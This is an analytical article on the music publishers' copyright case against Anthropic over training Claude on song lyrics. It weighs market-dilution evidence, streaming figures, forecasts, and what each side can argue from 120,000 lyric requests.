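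Forecasts for songwriters are much gloomier than the current streaming data. According to the CISAC forecast that RIAA cited, which comes from a study Deezer took part in, up to €4 billion of music creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI music spreads. It assumes that by 2028 AI music will bring in about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply ready-made tracks for films and advertisements.

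If genuine listening to AI songs is now below 0.45% of streams, as the Deezer figures suggest, it would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach 20%. That is possible, given how quickly AI has improved, but Deezer's 2026 figures don't show that such growth has started. The assumption about music libraries is easier to believe. People who need 30 seconds of cheerful background music rarely care who made it, though much of that music has no lyrics for Claude to write.

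Universal's own results don't show a loss of market share. Music Business Worldwide quoted Nash as saying that Universal had its highest share of recorded music since 2013 in the year when AI uploads surged. He called this "empirical disproof" that dilution caused any problem with the company's market share. Universal's share of music publishing, the business at issue in this lawsuit, also reached a record 24% in 2025, according to Quartr's *Universal Music Group (UMG) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

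However, market share is a poor test of dilution. If AI songs took 1% of every music company's income, each company would keep the same share of what was left. Universal can also gain share by having more hits or buying competitors. A better test would be whether royalties fell more for songs especially exposed to AI competition, such as the background music on study playlists, than for other songs after AI tracks became common.

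According to PayAuthors, Anthropic's September reply cited an expert's analysis that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. This is relevant to whether people ask Claude for existing lyrics instead of visiting a licensed site, but it doesn't test dilution. Fans could keep looking up "American Pie" as often as ever even if advertisers stopped hiring songwriters.

### A model trained without the lyrics

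Even if songs with words by Claude take money from human writers, the publishers still have to connect that loss to the copying. The useful comparison is between Claude and the model Anthropic would have built without the publishers' lyrics.

Anthropic admits that it trained at least one Claude model on a dataset with the lyrics of at least 100 of the 499 songs, Music Business Worldwide reported. But it describes lyrics as a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered. At an assumed 300 words each, the 499 songs contain about 150,000 words, or one in every 2 million if the training data had 300 billion. Even if each lyric appeared on 100 web pages, the songs would make up only one word in 20,000.

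Repetition helps a model memorise text. The publishers quote an internal Anthropic memo from August 2023, which stated that AI models "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Memorisation helps explain how Claude could recite a hit song word for word. But a model that has memorised "Roar" hasn't necessarily learned anything from it that would improve a new song about a lighthouse keeper.

The result also depends on which songs the comparison model is trained without. Removing the 499 songs would probably change very little. The publishers say in Concord Music Group's motion that they own or control rights in millions of compositions, and a model trained without all of those might write noticeably worse pop songs. A model trained without any unlicensed lyrics would write the worst songs, so the publishers should want that comparison.

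An experiment with prose suggests what training on particular works can do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and several AI models, including Claude, to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in short passages. The 159 readers who compared the passages didn't know who or what had written them. When the researchers simply prompted the models, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. When they finetuned ChatGPT on a single author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the AI versions for both style and quality.

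The publishers can use this result to argue that copying a writer's work makes a model a much better substitute for that writer. But the result came from concentrated training on one author, whereas Anthropic mixed lyrics into Claude's general training data. Claude's songwriting therefore has more in common with the output of the prompted models, which the experts disliked even though those models' general training had probably included many of the authors' books.

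In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on openly licensed and public-domain text, and found that they performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This supports both Anthropic's claim that Claude would be almost as capable without the publishers' songs and the publishers' reply that Anthropic could have left them out. But the tests covered skills such as general knowledge, reasoning and coding, and a model could do well on all of them and still write bad lyrics.

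A blind comparison of two small models, one trained with modern lyrics and one without, would test songwriting directly. About 2,400 independent judgments would measure the preference to within two percentage points, by the formula the parties used for the 2025 sample. If people chose the model trained with lyrics 70% of the time, the publishers would have good evidence that the copying produced a stronger competitor. A result of 51% would suggest that Claude's songs would compete with theirs almost as well without the copying. Small models may not behave like large ones, but the test would still give better evidence than either side seems to have now.

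The loss caused by the copying depends on what share of the streams would not have happened without training on unlicensed lyrics. If that share were one-fifth in the high case, the copying would account for $144,000 of the $720,000.

### What the publishers can build on the figure

The figure helps the publishers mainly because it concerns real users. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had almost no evidence that anyone used Llama to write competing books, while the publishers can show that many people asked Claude for new songs, at a time when it was probably much less popular and less capable than it is now. The publishers insist in their motion, quoted by Complete Music Update, that the harm "is not hypothetical", and the requests show that at least the demand for lyrics is real.

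They don't have to show that 120,000 requests caused a measurable loss. Under the rule about widespread conduct, Judge Lee has to consider what would happen if every AI company trained on lyrics without permission, so the size of the whole market for AI songs matters more than Claude's part in it. With a fixed royalty pool, each $100 of a publisher's streaming royalties would lose about the same percentage as the AI songs' share of paid streams:

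| AI songs' share of paid streams | Basis | Loss per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | Deezer's upper figure, with 85% removed as fraud | $0.45 |
| 3% | Deezer's upper figure, if it paid for every stream | $3 |
| 20% | The share of streaming revenue assumed for 2028 in the CISAC forecast | $20 |

Under *Campbell*, the effect must be substantially adverse. A jury might not consider 45 cents substantial, but it would hardly dismiss $20. The publishers' best argument is therefore about the future, and they need a witness who can explain why listening will grow when it has barely changed in 2026 despite the surge in uploads. One reason to expect growth is that AI models are improving rapidly.

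The burden of proof helps the publishers with the steps that nobody has measured. Anthropic has the chat records and can see how often users come back to revise a lyric. If Judge Lee accepts the dilution theory, Anthropic can't win just by pointing out that the publishers haven't traced a lyric from Claude to Spotify.

### Why Anthropic can accept the figure

Anthropic can accept that people asked Claude for lyrics 120,000 times and still argue that the number would be much the same whether or not those lyrics harmed anyone. People would ask just as often if they only wanted birthday verses and classroom raps as they would if Claude were ruining songwriters. Because the number is equally likely in both cases, it gives a judge no reason to prefer either theory.

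This is a strong reply to the total number of requests alone, and it also fits Lee's October question about demand. It is weaker against a count of particular kinds of request. Requests for a jingle for a named product, or for a song "like" one that an advertiser couldn't afford to license, would be more common if Claude were replacing paid work.

Anthropic can add that songwriters use Claude, that hardly anyone chooses to listen to AI songs, and that Universal reports no material loss. It can also accept that Claude competes with human writers but deny that training on the publishers' lyrics is what enabled it to compete. Complete Music Update summarised a further argument, that no particular lyric by Claude replaces any particular lyric it was trained on. This seems true of most new songs, but Judge Chhabria's version of dilution doesn't require one-for-one replacement, so the argument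 works only if Lee rejects his view of the law.

Both sides could learn more from records they already have. If Oppenheim's number is a count from the sample, reading a random 400 of the 120,000 requests would be enough to estimate the share of users who mentioned a client, a product or a planned release to within about five percentage points. If it is an estimate for the whole of Claude.ai, the sample should contain roughly 600 to 3,000 requests for lyrics, few enough for a small team to read them all. Many users don't explain why they want a song, so the result would be a minimum for commercial use. Reading what the same users typed next, where the sample includes it, would show how many asked Claude for chords, a title or help getting the song onto Spotify.
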